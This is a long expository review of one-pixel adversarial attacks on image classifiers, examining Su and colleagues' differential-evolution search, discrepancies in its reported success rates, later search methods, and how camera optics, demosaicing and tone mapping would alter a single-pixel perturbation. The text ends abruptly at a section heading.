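# One-pixel attacks and real cameras: reproducibility, physical realism and risk

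## One altered pixel and the path from scene to classifier

A one-pixel attack changes the colour of one pixel in a picture so that an image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "cat" or "stop sign" to pictures, labels it wrongly. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) reported finding such a change for 68% of the images they tried from one set of tiny photographs and 16% from a set of larger ones. In their experiments, as in nearly all later ones, the change is an edit to a finished digital image. An outsider has no such file to edit when the classifier's images come from a camera watching a road or a doorway. The attacker would have to alter the scene, the lens or the camera's electronics so that a particular pixel had a particular colour when it reached the classifier. How much the laboratory result matters in practice depends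 on whether anyone could do this reliably with a real camera.

One-pixel attacks grew out of work on much fainter changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a hardly visible change spread over a whole photograph could make a neural network mislabel it, and they coined the term "adversarial example". In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan asked whether changing a single pixel could be enough, but mainly as a step towards an attack on more pixels. A year later, Su and colleagues developed an attack that changed only one pixel.

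### What a classifier receives and returns

A classifier's input is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value for each pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale it to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. Inception v3, a network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

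The output is a shorter list, with one number for each category. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which each number lies between 0 and 1, the numbers add up to 1, and the label is the category with the largest number. An attacker can therefore change the label without reducing the correct category's number to zero. If "cat" is at 0.48 and "dog" is at 0.45, a small shift in these numbers is enough.

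An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". In an experiment on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that such changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise made them hard for a person to read. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong, computed for specific networks, reduced the accuracy of those networks to zero.

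### How large is a one-pixel change?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in three ways, and a one-pixel change looks very small by one measure and very large by another. For example, in a three-by-three greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, one perturbation might add 0.02 to all nine pixels, while another might raise a single pixel from 0.1 (nearly black) to 1.0 (white) and leave the other eight unchanged.

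| Measure | How to compute it | All nine pixels, +0.02 each | One pixel, from 0.1 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the pixels that differ | 9 | 1 |
| L2 | Square each change, add them up, take the square root | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| L∞ | Take the largest single change | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The one-pixel change is the smallest possible by L0, but by L∞ it is 45 times larger than adding 0.02 to every pixel. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines L0 as the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. L2 reflects both the number of altered pixels and the amount of change, so which of the two changes is larger depends on the size of the image. On a greyscale image of 227 by 227 pixels, adding 0.02 to every pixel gives an L2 size of 4.54, while the single white pixel still measures 0.9.

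*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* counts a pixel once if any of its three colour values differ, but an older attack it discusses counts each value separately, so one recoloured pixel can count as three changes. The phrase "one-pixel attack" follows the first convention, and the attacker may change all three values of the pixel.

Su and colleagues defined their attack as a search for the perturbation that most raises the probability of a wrong category while changing at most one pixel (an L0 size of at most 1) by any amount. Most other digital attacks can change every pixel, but only by a small amount. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, for example, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) limited most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, because people see these as slight noise or do not notice them at all. A one-pixel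 attack can change a value by up to 255 steps.

In a valid image, the attack cannot move a pixel's value outside the allowed range. Some of the altered pixels in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's simplest experiments did have values outside that range, which they called a shortcoming. A program can accept a value brighter than white, but an ordinary image file cannot store one. A small L0 size also doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice the change. A white dot on a dark background is easy to see in a 32-pixel-wide picture once the picture is enlarged, and none of the three measures tracks human perception exactly.

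### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers call a statement of these things a threat model. A targeted attack aims for one specific wrong label, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, which is easier. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated aim, so a method's targeted and untargeted rates are different quantities.

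Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. The attack by Su and colleagues is black-box in that it does not require access to the network's internals, but it does require the probabilities that the network gives after each trial edit. NIST calls such attacks score-based and separates them from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. The distinction matters in practice because a product that shows its users only a label, or only the action a machine takes, does not supply the probabilities that guide the search.

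Attacks also differ in where the attacker acts. A digital attack edits the image file or the array of numbers after capture, while a physical attack changes the scene, the lighting or the lens so that the camera records the perturbation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that digital perturbations tend to transfer badly to the physical world because they are faint and cover the whole image, and a camera does not capture them clearly. A one-pixel change can be as strong as the attacker likes, but it occupies almost no area and has to land in exactly the right place.

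Most physical-world attacks alter a larger area than one pixel. An adversarial patch is a visible printed or projected region that usually covers many pixels and can differ from its surroundings by any amount. To keep a patch effective as conditions change, designers often use expectation over transformation, in which they simulate many viewpoints, lighting conditions and distortions and optimise the perturbation for its average effect over all of them. The one-pixel search of Su and colleagues instead tests each candidate on one fixed image.

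### The camera pipeline

A chain of optics, electronics and software connects a scene to a classifier. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard sequence for a single photograph. The sequence below adds the lens at the start and the classifier's preparation step at the end.

1. The lens gathers light from the scene and focuses it on the sensor.
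2. A mosaic of colour filters admits only red, green or blue light to each sensor pixel, a single light-sensitive site on the chip.
3. Each site builds up electric charge during the exposure, and converters turn that charge into a number at readout.
4. A circuit or cable carries the stream of raw numbers to the image signal processor, usually a dedicated chip.
5. The processor corrects the black level and the darkening towards the edges of the frame, and fills in values for sites that the factory has listed as defective.
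6. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at every site from the neighbouring sites.
7. White balance rescales the three colours to offset the tint of the lighting.
8. Colour conversion translates the sensor's own colours into a standard colour space, often with adjustments to the manufacturer's taste.
9. Tone mapping squeezes the 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels of the raw data into the smaller number that the finished image can hold, often 256.
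10. Noise reduction smooths out variation that resembles random noise.
11. Resizing fits the picture to a chosen output size.
12. Compression, typically in the JPEG format, shrinks the file at the cost of some detail.
13. The classifier's software crops or resizes the result again to the fixed dimensions that the network accepts.

Real devices depart from this order. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) places noise reduction before demosaicing, and Delbracio and colleagues note that some processors reduce noise twice. Many phones also merge a burst of frames into one picture. Car cameras differ too. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes sensors with clear filters instead of coloured ones at some sites, and other sensors that combine exposures to capture very bright and very dark areas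 in the same view.

A sensor pixel records one colour at one site, whereas a network pixel is one pixel of the resized image that the model receives and usually draws on many sites. If a square sensor has 3,000 sites on each side and the network takes an image 300 pixels wide, each network pixel corresponds to a block of 10 by 10 sites. The one-pixel attack alters a network pixel, so someone who wanted to cause it optically would need to control the light over roughly that whole block and leave the surrounding blocks unchanged.

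### Three places where a perturbation can enter

An attacker can add a perturbation to the scene or lens, to the sensor, or to the file after capture. The choice determines how many of the stages above act on the perturbation before it reaches the model.

Changes to the scene include stickers on road signs, projected patterns and beams of light. Anything placed on the lens belongs in the same group, because it also reaches the sensor as light. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents a printed lens sticker that makes a classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints. These perturbations pass through the entire pipeline. An attacker can alter the scene without access to the camera, but must be able to touch it to apply a lens sticker.

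An attacker can bypass the optics and interfere with the sensor's data directly. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) models a camera system as a sensor that sends raw pixel data to a separate processing unit over an exposed link. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that an attacker can aim electromagnetic signals at the circuits and superimpose false data on the true data in transit. The false data still goes through demosaicing and all later processing, and earlier experiments found that the image processor does not remove it. These attacks are neither clearly digital nor clearly physical, since the attacker edits no file and changes no object in view. Some attacks with light are also hard to classify. A flickering light source can draw stripes across the image by exploiting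 the line-by-line readout of common chips. Kühr and colleagues class this as a sensor attack for that reason, although the light enters through the lens.

After capture, the attacker edits pixel values directly, in a stored file, on a network connection or in the memory of the computer that runs the model. Su and colleagues changed the image at the size the network receives, so no camera stage processed the altered pixel afterwards. In a real system, this requires some kind of break-in. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a scenario in which intruders reach a car maker's firmware servers and tamper with images across a whole fleet.

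### Two senses of "reproducible"

A report that an attack "could not be reproduced" can mean either that other researchers tried to repeat a published result and did not get it, or that the attack worked as published but stopped working under changed conditions, such as with another camera, in evening light or from a metre further back. Hamon and Junklewitz call the first issue reproducibility and the second applicability. Their test of a traffic-sign attack shows why the distinction is useful. Using their own code, they came close to the published success rate, but the rate fell considerably when they swapped in a different set of simulated distortions.

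"Reproducibility" and related terms have no settled meaning. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found that the term covered eight separate topics. Since 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery has used "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same experimental setup and "replicability" when the setup is also different, according to *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024). Both terms concern repeating a published finding. The nearest term for changed conditions in Raff and colleagues' scheme is "adaptability", which means that the original code gives similar results on new data. Only 4% of the papers they reviewed were mainly about it.

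Kurakin and colleagues measured how transformations such as printing and photographing affect adversarial examples. They defined the destruction rate as the share of working adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. An example counts as working if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the perturbed image wrongly. If an attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 correctly labelled images, and photographing those 60 restores the correct label on 45, the success rate on files is 60% and the destruction rate is 75%. The remaining 15 images still fool the classifier through the camera. Rerunning the code and photographing printed images would therefore give different but correct counts of successful attacks, 60 and 15.

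## Digital experiments: finding a pixel that changes the label

Su and colleagues introduced the standard search method for one-pixel attacks and reported the success rates that others quote most often. Later teams have changed the search method, the network or the images, but have usually kept the basic set-up.

### How the search works

Each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture can take any of 16,777,216 colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel edits. A computer that tested 10,000 edits a second would need about 20 days to try them all on one picture. Su and colleagues used an optimisation method that tries at most about 40,000 edits.

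They wrote the attacker's task as a problem with one constraint. Let x be the original image, e the perturbation, ‖e‖₀ its L0 size, and f_adv the probability that the network gives to the wrong category the attacker wants. The attacker then has to

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1.

Many other attacks use the network's internals to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value. This is little help in choosing which pixel to change, because there is nothing halfway between changing one pixel and changing another. *BruSLeAttack* (2024), a paper on attacks that change a small number of pixels, describes how the search gets harder when an attacker may change several, since it must then choose a set of positions and a colour for each. Minimising the number of pixels is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

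Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which needs only a score for each guess. In their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

1. The program creates 400 candidates. Each is a list of five numbers: the position of a pixel (x, y) and its new red, green and blue values (R, G, B).
2. For each candidate, the program makes the edit on a copy of the picture, runs the network and records the probability of the wanted category. This score is the candidate's fitness.
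3. The program combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, the children, and scores them in the same way.
4. Each child competes with the old candidate at the same place in the list, its parent, and the program keeps whichever scores higher.
5. The program repeats the third and fourth steps for up to 100 generations. It stops early if the wanted category passes a probability of 90%.

To make a child, the program picks three candidates at random, a, b and c, and calculates a + 0.5 × (b − c) for each of the five numbers. The 0.5 is the scale factor, and a larger value would give longer jumps. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the attacker wants the label "dog". One update could look like this:

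| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate a | 12 | 20 | 180 | 40 | 90 |
| Candidate b | 18 | 9 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| Candidate c | 10 | 15 | 130 | 60 | 110 |
| Half of (b − c) | 4 | −3 | 60 | 30 | −40 |
| Child | 16 | 17 | 240 | 70 | 50 |

The child changes the pixel at position (16, 17) to orange-red. If the parent's edit gives "dog" a probability of 0.22, a child that reaches 0.31 replaces the parent, while one that reaches only 0.19 is discarded. When the differences between candidates are large, the children land in new parts of the picture. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments.

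Differential evolution usually has one more step, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*. After making the new candidate, the program replaces some of the candidate's numbers with the parent's. Su and colleagues left this step out, so the parent only provides the score that its child must beat.

They drew the starting colours from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, which puts almost a third of the draws below 0 or above 255. The paper does not specify whether their program redrew those values or moved them to the nearest limit. Moving them would have made fully dark and fully bright values common from the start. The paper also does not specify how the program rounds a fractional position.

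The attack changes only one pixel but needs extensive access to both the network and the picture. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, it took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 trial edits, or 31 to 50 generations, and each trial edit requires a query to the network. The attacker also needs a copy of the whole picture. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up on five-pixel attacks, defends changing more pixels on the grounds that the attacker needs access to every pixel anyway to find the best one.

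### Two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by passing small filters across it. These were the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16, all designs from 2013 and 2014. For the main experiment, the team drew 500 random pictures for each network from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle. Its test set has 300,000 pictures, many of them visibly altered. The team noticed duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and a few random bad pixels. They considered these flaws a fair imitation of practical conditions, but the procedure that produced them is not public.

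The researchers ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for every wrong category, and counted an untargeted success if at least one of them worked. They later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10's original test pictures, using 500 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and got very different results.

| Success rate | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle pictures, any wrong label | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
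| Kaggle pictures, one chosen wrong label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original pictures, any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original pictures, one chosen wrong label | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

The famous 68% is the average of the top row. The average for the original pictures is about 30%, and attacks aimed at one particular wrong label succeeded only about one time in 20.

Part of the gap arises because the original pictures contain less noise than the Kaggle ones. The networks are therefore more accurate and more confident on them, and a single pixel must shift the scores further to change the label. Su and colleagues also selected the pictures differently. On the original set, they attacked only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, while on the Kaggle set they included mislabelled pictures and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. When a network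 mislabels a picture, it often gives two categories similar scores, so a small change can switch the label.

They also retrained the networks with small changes to their structure, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. But how they counted untargeted successes had little effect. When Su and colleagues derived the untargeted rates for the original pictures from targeted attacks, as they had on Kaggle, they got 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the rates from a direct untargeted search.

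The original test set better shows how often one pixel turns a correct label into a wrong one. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later study with the same search settings, also counts only attacks on correctly labelled pictures. The lower rates may still understate how often a one-pixel attack is possible, because the search tests a tiny fraction of the possible edits and can miss one that would work. Su and colleagues expected longer searches to succeed more often.

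The networks' average confidence in the wrong labels also fell, from 74% on the Kaggle pictures to between 54% and 60% in the untargeted attacks on the original ones. A new stopping rule probably explains at least some of the drop. On the Kaggle pictures, the targeted search continued until the wrong category passed 90% or time ran out, but on the original pictures it stopped as soon as the wrong category overtook the right one.

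Some wrong labels were much easier to reach than others. Changing one pixel could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into a car. Most pairs of categories that were easy to confuse in one direction were also easy to confuse in the other, but on the original pictures, one pixel often turned a ship into an aeroplane and seldom the reverse. In rare cases, a single picture could be given any of the wrong labels. Su and colleagues show a dog that AllConv assigned to each of the nine other categories, depending on which pixel they changed and how.

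The one-pixel attack is weak compared with attacks that change more pixels. Su and colleagues compared their results on the original pictures with those of two other attacks. An older one changed 33 pixels and fooled Network in Network on 97.89% of pictures, and another changed all 1,024 and reached 93.67%. The one-pixel rates in the same table are 35.20% and 31.40%, although the caption suggests that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". Allowing a few more pixels helps a great deal. On the Kaggle pictures, changing three instead of one raised the untargeted rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%.

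The headline success rate has changed over time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites Su and colleagues as fooling networks on 70.97% of pictures with 97.47% confidence. An earlier version of their paper gives 68.36% and 73.22%, and the final version gives 67.97% and 74.03%. None of the final Kaggle percentages matches a whole number of pictures out of 500; 68.71%, for example, would be 343.55 pictures. The untargeted rates on the original set do match, at 113, 176 and 157 pictures. Either the sample size or the Kaggle percentages are therefore not exactly as stated, though this hardly affects the size of the effect.

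### How common are vulnerable pixels?

To test whether differential evolution helped, Su and colleagues also tried random pixels and colours on the Kaggle pictures. These random edits fooled AllConv on 49.70% of pictures, Network in Network on 41.72% and VGG16 on 15.57%. Differential evolution did better by 19 percentage points on AllConv and 48 on VGG16. They concluded that pixels able to change the label are quite common in the AllConv and Network in Network experiments.

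How often a random one-pixel edit changes the label depends on how many edits were tried, and the paper gives two different numbers. One passage describes 100 random edits per picture, while the next gives both the random and guided searches a budget of 80,000 evaluations. The larger number does not fit the guided search either, since 400 candidates over 100 generations make 40,000. If 100 random edits give an even chance of fooling a network on some picture, roughly one edit in 145 works on it. If it takes 80,000, the figure is roughly one in 115,000. An accidental speck of noise might plausibly change a label now and then at the first rate, but would be very unlikely to at the second.

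Other studies also suggest that a vulnerable picture tends to have more than one weak spot. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* reports that pixels next to the one the attack had found tended to be vulnerable too, so the weakness seems to belong to a small region rather than one exact point. Zhao and colleagues set out to map such regions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their version of differential evolution penalises candidates that crowd together, so that one run returns successful pixels in many places, including the background.

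Successful edits usually change the pixel's colour drastically. The average change per colour channel was 123 steps out of 255 for AllConv, 133 for Network in Network and 145 for VGG16. That is about half the available range, and eight or nine times the 16-step maximum that Kurakin and colleagues allowed in their tests with printed pictures. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* points out that the fitness function contains no term for the amount of distortion, so a barely visible edit scores the same as a glaring one if both have the same effect on the network.

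### The ImageNet result

Su and colleagues also tested larger photographs from ImageNet on a version of the 2012 network AlexNet. They report that one pixel changed the label of 16.04% of them, with the pixel altered by an average of 158 steps per channel. They say they used 105 pictures, but 16 of 105 would be 15.24% and 17 would be 16.19%. Seventeen of 106 is 16.04%, so the sample may have had one more picture. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 24%.

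How the image files were prepared matters for anyone who wants to apply this result to cameras. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files of various sizes. To minimise outside influences, Su and colleagues converted them to PNG, which stores every pixel exactly, and then resized them to 227 by 227 pixels by the nearest-neighbour method, which copies existing pixels instead of blending them. They edited a pixel only after these steps, so it reached the network without any further compression, blending or resizing. They warned that a different preparation, such as cropping the centre of the photograph, could change the success rate, and left that test for future work.

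Larger images may well be safer, but comparing the 16% for ImageNet with the CIFAR-10 figures cannot establish this, because the experiments differed in other ways. The ImageNet pictures have about 50 times as many pixels, yet the search had the same budget, so it explored them far less thoroughly. The ImageNet experiment also used a different network and 1,000 categories instead of 10, and its fitness function lowered the probability of the true category instead of raising that of a chosen wrong one. Its network, AlexNet, was a much weaker classifier, with an accuracy of 57.3% on unaltered pictures.

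The network had low confidence in the wrong labels, giving them an average probability of 22.91%. Su and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the output as nearly uniform across the categories, since an even split over 1,000 categories would give each one 0.1%.

A rough calculation suggests why picture size should matter. Suppose a network gave equal weight to every number in its input. Changing one pixel can move three numbers by at most 255 steps each, or 765 steps in total. A 32-by-32 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the largest one-pixel change would have the same effect as moving every number by about a quarter of a step. In a 227-by-227 picture, which has 154,587 numbers, it would have the same effect as moving every number by about one two-hundredth of a step.

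Real networks do not weigh all their inputs equally. One-pixel attacks succeed where some pixels affect the output much more than others, or where an image is already close to the border between two categories. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of tiny changes to many input values, but Su and colleagues took the one-pixel results to suggest that such accumulation is not always necessary.

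### Other search methods

Later researchers kept the five-number candidate but looked for better ways to search. In *Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks*, Clare, Marques and Correia (2024) compared differential evolution with a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES on CIFAR-10. The genetic algorithm combines parts of good candidates and adds random changes. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps adjusting its centre and shape to fit the best ones. The researchers measured each method's success rate, number of evaluations, number of different attacks found per picture, coverage of the search space and distortion of the image. Using the same pictures and networks for every method makes the comparison fairer than one between results from separate papers.

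In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023), Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen try to reduce the number of queries by starting from a sketch, a short attack program with some conditions left blank. These conditions refer to the image's pixels and the classifier's outputs. A second program, OPPSLA, fills in the blanks for a given classifier by testing conditions on training images and favouring those that lead to a successful pixel in fewer queries. The finished attack can then use information from the training images, whereas differential evolution starts from scratch on each image.

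On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen matched or beat the success rates of existing attacks, often with a tenth of the queries. The programs that OPPSLA generated for one classifier also worked on others. These results make the attack more practical against an online service that limits or charges for queries, but they don't help an attacker place the pixel in a physical scene, because the programs still edit the image directly.

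In March 2026, Nam and colleagues published an attack for high-resolution images in the journal *Mathematics*. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a finite-difference method with momentum. Such a method changes a value slightly, measures how the network's probabilities change, and uses the result to choose the next step, while momentum carries part of each step into the next. The attack needed about 50.3% fewer queries in tests on three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The review gives no success rate, and the reduction in queries alone does not show how many high-resolution images have a vulnerable pixel.

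According to the review, RISOPA, an earlier method from the same group, ran up to 57 times faster than differential evolution with a comparable success rate on CIFAR-10, but it needs partial access to the model. Medical researchers have mostly stayed with the original method. For example, *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) uses the same five numbers and differential evolution with 200 candidates on images of tissue.

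### Larger pictures and newer networks

Most one-pixel research uses pictures far smaller than those in current products. According to a review of 32 studies by Morshed and colleagues, the field depends heavily on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. They rated only four of the studies as using highly diverse data. *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* treats a one-pixel attack as impractical at 224 by 224 pixels, unlike at 32 by 32, and changes several pixels instead.

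The evidence also comes almost entirely from convolutional networks, such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers before comparing the patches with one another. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with captions, often uses a vision transformer for the pictures. Morshed and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found virtually no standardised one-pixel results for vision transformers, the related Swin design or the image encoders of models like CLIP. None of the 32 studies they reviewed measured whether cutting a picture into patches gives any protection.

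Vision transformers might be harder to fool with a one-pixel attack because they divide images into patches, which could dilute the effect of one pixel. A common patch size is 16 by 16, so the altered pixel is grouped with 255 others. But a standard vision transformer first computes weighted sums of the patch's 768 colour values, and an extreme change to a value with a large weight can still shift the result considerably. The published success rates provide little evidence about transformers' resistance until someone runs the same attack on transformers and convolutional networks with the same pictures and budget.

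Morshed and colleagues are clear about this gap in most of their review, but not in one table. There they rate ordinary photographs as less vulnerable than other images, partly on the grounds that vision transformers spread their attention over the whole picture. No one-pixel study in the review tested that explanation.

### Can other researchers repeat the results?

Morshed and colleagues rated 28 of the 32 studies as reproducible and the other four as partly reproducible. The ratings are based on how well each paper documents its methods, code and experiments, not on rerunning the experiments. Only two of the 32 studies came with a complete code repository.

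Clare and colleagues document their experiments more fully. Their public code includes a script that tests the networks and selects the pictures, separate scripts for the three evolutionary methods and a random baseline, and the statistical tests, so another team can run all four searches under the same conditions and check the comparison.

The original experiment is harder to repeat exactly. Su and colleagues chose their pictures at random and trained the networks themselves, so another team would need the same pictures and trained networks. The search is also random, so a rerun could reasonably aim for a similar success rate rather than the same successful pixels. With 500 pictures and a success rate near 31%, the random choice of pictures alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The results on the original test set are the more useful target because that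 set is public and its pictures have no unexplained alterations.

The review is a good guide to what researchers have studied but an unreliable source for individual numbers. It gives success rates of "up to 68% on CIFAR-10" without mentioning the altered Kaggle pictures or the much lower rates on the original ones. It attributes Su and colleagues' 16% result on ImageNet to a paper on tissue images in one place and to a paper on defending X-ray classifiers in another. It also credits Su and colleagues with a 58.68% success rate on LeNet, a network they did not test, and with a genetic algorithm they did not use.

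Its entry for CMA-ES cites Clare and colleagues for results on traffic signs and handwritten digits, although their experiments used CIFAR-10. Its entry for OPPSLA reports a threefold reduction in queries, but Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report that it was often tenfold.

Morshed and colleagues' account of how they selected studies also has problems. They report removing 3,647 of 3,929 search results as duplicates, which left 282. But 3,113 of the results came from Google Scholar alone, so Google Scholar would have to have listed the same papers many times. Some of the removed records were probably not duplicates, and the review may have missed relevant work, including tests on newer networks.

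Morshed and colleagues caution against ranking attacks by the success rates they list, because the studies used different pictures, networks, aims and search budgets. The gap in success rates between Su and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 experiments illustrates the problem.

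## Optics and image processing: what a camera does to a single odd pixel

The one-pixel edits in these experiments were fed directly to the network. A camera would have to produce the same edit from light, and its lens, sensor and software would each change it. To estimate how much, we can use a light grey spot with a value of 200 on a uniform dark grey background of 60, on the 0-to-255 scale of a finished image. The difference of 140 steps is typical of Su and colleagues' successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

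The camera's effect on the spot depends mostly on the spot's size. The calculations below compare a spot that covers one sensor pixel with a sticker as wide as one network pixel.

### The size of a pixel on a road sign

If a road sign 75 cm wide exactly fills an input of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers a square 2.3 cm wide on the sign. With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the square is 3.3 mm wide. If the sign spans a quarter of the picture's width, the squares are four times as wide, at 9.4 cm and 1.3 cm.

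The width that a single sensor pixel sees follows from similar triangles:

footprint = pixel pitch × distance / focal length.

The pixel pitch is the spacing between neighbouring sites on the chip. With a pitch of 3.45 micrometres (µm), a 6 mm lens and a sign 10 m away, each site's footprint is 5.75 mm wide, so the sign spans about 130 sites. This gives a 32-pixel input about four sites per network pixel in each direction, but it is too few for a 224-pixel input, so the software would have to enlarge the image of the sign and estimate the missing detail. At this distance, a 3.3 mm sticker would fill only about a third of the area of one site's footprint. It would fill the whole footprint only within 5.8 m of the camera, whereas the 2.3 cm sticker would do so from up to 41 m away.

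### Blur from the lens

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes a recorded image as the scene blurred twice, once by the lens and once by the area of each pixel. Even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small bright disk with faint rings around it, called an Airy pattern. *The Diffraction Limit and f/#*, by the lens maker Edmund Optics, gives the disk's diameter as about 2.44 × wavelength × f-number, where the f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening.

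Delbracio and colleagues give pixel sizes from roughly 1.5 µm or less in phones to about 4 µm in large single-lens reflex cameras. Edmund Optics lists sizes of 1.67 to 5.5 µm for industrial cameras. The table compares the disk for green light (520 nm) with three of these pixel sizes.

| f-number | Disk diameter | In 1.5 µm pixels | In 3.45 µm pixels | In 4 µm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.78 µm | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
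| 2 | 2.54 µm | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2.8 | 3.55 µm | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.08 µm | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 10.15 µm | 6.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

On a phone with an f/2 lens, no point in the scene can light up one photosite alone. The disk's width slightly overstates the blur, because the light is concentrated in the middle, and the area at least half as bright as the peak is less than half as wide as the disk. Commonlands' *Machine Vision Resolution Guide* therefore describes a gradual loss of contrast as the lens opening narrows. These figures are still a best case, because imperfect lenses, poor focus and movement all add blur.

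Diffraction blurs the larger sticker only slightly. If the software reduces a picture of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels to 227 by 227, the input size in Su and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, each network pixel covers a square 4.76 sensor sites wide, or 16.4 µm at a pitch of 3.45 µm. The diffraction disk at f/2.8 is about a fifth of that width, so it softens the sticker's edges and leaves most of its area intact.

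### One colour per site

A one-pixel attack can set a pixel to any mixture of red, green and blue, but a single sensor site records only one of the three. In the common Bayer pattern, half of the sites record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, as *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) explains. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each site, so two-thirds of the values in the finished picture are estimates.

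The simplest form of demosaicing fills in each missing colour by averaging the nearest sites of that colour. If one red site reads 140 steps too high, on the same 0-to-255 scale, the result is a reddish blotch of nine pixels. The red value is too high by 140 in that pixel, by 70 in the four pixels that share an edge with it, and by 35 in the four at its corners. Green sites are closer together, so the same error at a green site affects five pixels, by 140 in the centre and 35 in the other four.

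Most cameras use more elaborate methods. Delbracio and colleagues describe one that gives more weight to similar neighbours to avoid blurring edges. The method in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement* also uses the other colours to estimate a missing value, so a wrong red reading can affect nearby green and blue values.

Later colour processing changes the spot again. Colour conversion mixes red, green and blue, so a deviation in red alone usually changes all three values. The tone curve then makes the size of the deviation depend on the background. With the curve of sRGB, the most common colour space for displays, extra light equal to a tenth of the full range adds about 89 steps to a black background but only about 12 to a background just below white. An attacker who wants a change of 140 steps therefore needs a different amount of light on a dark sign than on a bright one.

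### Filters that remove outliers

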